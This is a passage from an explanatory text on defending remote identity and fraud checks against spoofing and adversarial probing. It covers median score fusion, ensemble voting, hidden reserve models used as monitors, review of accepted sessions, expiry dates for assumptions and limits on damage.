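With more than two measurements, a designer can limit the influence of each, for example by using the median instead of the average. Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016), in *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, combined samples from four fingers and a face for each of 85 virtual users, and replaced zero to five of the samples with forgeries. Suppose an impostor's five scores are 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.2 and, for a forged finger, 0.9. The average is 0.31, but the median is 0.2 and would still be 0.2 if the forgery scored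 1.0.

| Samples forged | Equal error rate, scores added | Equal error rate, median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.42% |
| One of five | 2.32% | 0.87% |
| Two of five | – | 1.20% |
| All five | 12.24% | – |

The median performed slightly worse when there were no forgeries but better when there were. Wild and colleagues then discarded outlying scores and added the results of liveness tests, which kept the equal error rate between 0.47% and 1.81% however many samples they forged. The fingerprint liveness test had been trained on the other hand's prints from the same collection of forgeries, so forgeries made from a new material might cause more errors.

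Rejecting anyone who failed any of the five liveness tests raised the equal error rate to about 22%. If errors were independent, five tests that each wrongly reject 5% of legitimate users would together reject 23% of them.

A median over four fingers and a face can still fail from a single cause. An attacker who can make one good silicone finger can probably make three, and three forged samples out of five are enough to control the median.

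### Many models trained on the same data

An ensemble combines models instead of sensors, with each model trained a little differently and voting on the answer. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, compared a single linear classifier with a vote among 50, each trained on a random half of the features. The five datasets included mouse movements of people and bots, and descriptions of phishing pages. The simulated attacker could submit inputs and learn only whether the system accepted them.

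Voting among 50 models made almost no difference. Attackers got past the ensemble in 93% to 99.6% of attempts, on average within one percentage point of their success rate against the single classifier. The models learned from the same data, and the attacker only has to fool their combined vote, which behaves like one classifier. The deepfake detector that combined pulse and lip features was similarly weak.

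The test was easier for the attacker than many real attacks, because any accepted input counted as a success. Someone who must disguise a particular malicious file has to change more features to get a majority of votes, and Sethi and colleagues acknowledge that voting makes such an attack harder.

They also tried answering at random, in proportion to the votes, to confuse an attacker probing the system. This cut the attack's success rate by about 23% on average, but an attacker who sent each probe five times and trusted only consistent answers recovered most of the loss.

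### Choosing checks that fail for different reasons

To find common causes of failure before attackers do, a designer can list single actions an attacker could take and mark which checks each would defeat. The table shows an example for a hypothetical remote identity check.

| One action by the attacker | Face match | Pulse in the video | Key on the customer's phone | Call to the number on file |
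|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injects an old recording of the customer | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Takes over the customer's phone | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Persuades support staff to reset the account | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Two actions defeat all four of the bank's checks, and so does a single phone call to the support desk. Adding a blink test would not help, because the customer blinks in the recording. Protecting the reset procedure would help more than adding any further sensor.

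The table suggests four questions to ask about each new check. First, does it have its own sensor? Everything that software extracts from one video fails if the video is fake. Second, did it learn from different data than the existing checks, so that it does not share a shortcut such as flicker? Third, does a different organisation control it, so that one deceived employee cannot override both checks? Fourth, does the effort of forging it grow with the number of victims? An attacker can use one program that imitates mouse movements against a million victims, but has to steal a physical key from each one.

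Extra sensors can work well. USC Viterbi's *Sensors and Sensibility* (2020) describes a project for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, that built new sensing hardware for faces, irises and fingerprints. In three weeks of outside tests, its accuracy in recognising forgeries was 100% for faces, 99.36% for irises and 99.08% for fingerprints. These figures come from the university's own news page. They cover each trait separately, so they do not show how well the three would work together. A website whose visitors have only ordinary webcams cannot use such hardware.

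Even a slight dependence between checks matters. If attackers pass each of two checks 5% of the time, they would pass both 0.25% of the time if the results were independent. A correlation of only 0.1 between the two results raises that to 0.73%, almost three times as much.

### Reserve checks

The operator needs to find out when a combination of checks has failed. In the earlier example, the number of alarms hardly changed when most attackers learned to show the required feature. Their attacks were among the accepted sessions, which nobody was examining.

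A reserve check is one that the system measures but does not act on, so attackers cannot learn about it by probing the system. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) proposes a design of this kind, in which one model makes the decisions and a hidden model is trained on separate features. A rise in disagreements between the two models is a warning, even before anyone knows which sessions were attacks.

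Sethi and colleagues measured how much attackers reveal in this way. They trained the model that made the decisions on half of the features, let a simulated attacker probe it, and then ran the attacks through a second model trained on the other half.

| Data | Attacks that passed the deciding model | Attacks that also passed the hidden model |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 99% | 67% |
| Mouse movements | 99% | 65% |
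| Phishing pages | 99% | 47% |
| Handwritten digits (two tests) | 99% | 32% |

The hidden model would have caught a third to two-thirds of the attacks that the deciding model accepted. Holding back half of the features lowered the deciding model's accuracy by less than five points, from 93.1% to 89.4% for phishing pages. That loss of accuracy may be too large where false alarms are already a problem.

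Whether such a warning stands out depends on how often the reserve check flags legitimate users. Suppose it flags half of the attackers and 0.1% of legitimate users. On the service with a million sessions a day, it would flag about 1,000 accepted sessions on a normal day and about 1,440, or 44% more, on a day when 900 attackers get through instead of 20. If it flagged 2% of legitimate users, the count would rise from about 19,790 to 20,230, and ordinary daily variation could easily hide the difference.

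One objection to the reserve check is that it depends on a secret. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, advise designers, as cryptographers do, to assume that very little can stay secret. Sethi and colleagues reply that the attacker may know which features exist and is only misled about which ones matter. That reply is not very convincing, because an attacker who learns which features matter can imitate them too. A stronger answer is that the reserve check warns the operator rather than blocking inputs, so if the secret leaks, the operator loses a warning and the other checks work as well as before.

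The reserve check also loses its secrecy once the operator starts rejecting people based on it, because attackers can then probe it like any other check. The operator therefore needs another one ready. The method works only against imitators, since someone who has bought an established account or injects a genuine recording has the hidden features as well as the visible ones.

The privacy objection is harder to answer because a reserve check collects data about every user, most of whom are innocent, for a purpose the operator cannot fully explain without weakening the check. If the data are biometric, a leak exposes traits that people cannot replace. An operator can reduce the harm by choosing features it already records, deleting the raw measurements quickly and keeping only daily totals. These totals can show that something has changed, but they are not enough to investigate individual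 sessions.

### Watching the people who were let in

Someone also has to look at accepted sessions to find out what the warning means. With 900 attacks among about 990,000 accepted sessions, a reviewer who examined 1,000 at random would have only a 60% chance of finding even one. Reviewing the 1,440 sessions that the reserve check flags in the example is more efficient, because nearly a third of them would be attacks. The reviewers' findings can then serve as labelled examples for retraining.

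Other signs, such as disputed payments and customer reports of account takeovers, do not depend on a model. They show that attackers got in but not how, and they arrive later because victims may take weeks to notice.

Defenders can watch for attacks in regions where models trained on different features disagree, but a careful attacker can try to avoid those regions. Sethi and colleagues measured how many attacks landed there. When the attacker discarded every probe that seemed doubtful, the measure fell from 0.19 to 0.002 on mouse movements and from 0.62 to 0.19 on phishing pages. When half of the features were held back, the measure for the same attacker was 0.075 and 0.56, respectively. Monitoring alone may therefore miss a careful attacker, but holding some features in reserve makes monitoring more effective.

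Strict checks can make it harder to recover from attacks. On the mouse data, Sethi and colleagues also tried a model that accepted only sessions very close to recorded human ones. It let through 88% of attacks, compared with 99% for an ordinary classifier. But 23% of the attacks on the strict model closely resembled genuine sessions, compared with 1% for the ordinary classifier, because the attacker had in effect learned from the strict model what genuine sessions look like. Those attacks are harder to find afterwards and harder to retrain against.

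### An expiry date for each assumption

Some assumptions fail without triggering any monitor. Designers can plan for this by giving each assumption an expiry date, after which the system stops relying on it unless someone has retested it against current forgeries. The blink test would have needed an early expiry date, since its designers saw blinking deepfakes within weeks. Typing profiles also need renewal within weeks, because legitimate users' typing changes. The European specification for injection attacks already works in a similar way, since it is provisional and has a scheduled review.

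The time between retests can be based on the damage an unnoticed failure would do. Suppose the service handles a million sessions a day and a failed check lets in 880 more attackers each day. If the check is equally likely to fail at any time and only a retest would reveal the failure, yearly retests would leave it unnoticed for six months on average, allowing about 160,000 extra intrusions. Monthly retests would reduce that to about 13,000.

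The argument for expiry dates rests on such histories and calculations, not on a comparison of operators who do and don't use them. Tests cost money, and a busy team may renew the date without retesting. Operators can keep an expired check to stop attackers who make no effort to evade it, as long as they don't count it as protection against the others.

### Limits on what one accepted session can do

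Every measure so far tries to recognise the attacker. A limit on damage works even when recognition fails, because it applies to everyone. A bank can cap transfers from a new device, delay a change of phone number by a day, or ask for a fresh signature before it adds another key.

Limits also reduce the attacker's profit. In the earlier example of stolen passwords, an attempt was worth 2.5 cents and cost 1.2 cents if the attacker could use one account 2,000 times. If the shop limits what an intruder can take to $2 instead of $5, an attempt is worth 1 cent and the attack loses money, even though the checks are no better. The attack is profitable only if $c < p\,v$, so the defender can make it unprofitable by raising $c$ or lowering $v$, and often has more control over $v$.

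Attackers can get around a per-session limit by taking a little from many accounts, so the system also needs a limit on what one device, address or receiving bank account can collect. Some harm can't be usefully capped, because an intruder may do all the intended damage by reading a single private message.

The burden falls on honest customers with unusual needs, such as someone paying the deposit on a house from a new phone. If 1% of customers reach a limit each month, a bank with a million customers must deal with 10,000 people a month. Asking these customers for additional proof is less burdensome than asking everyone at every login, but the proof must not depend on something the intruder has already defeated. A code sent to the same phone adds little if the intruder controls that phone.
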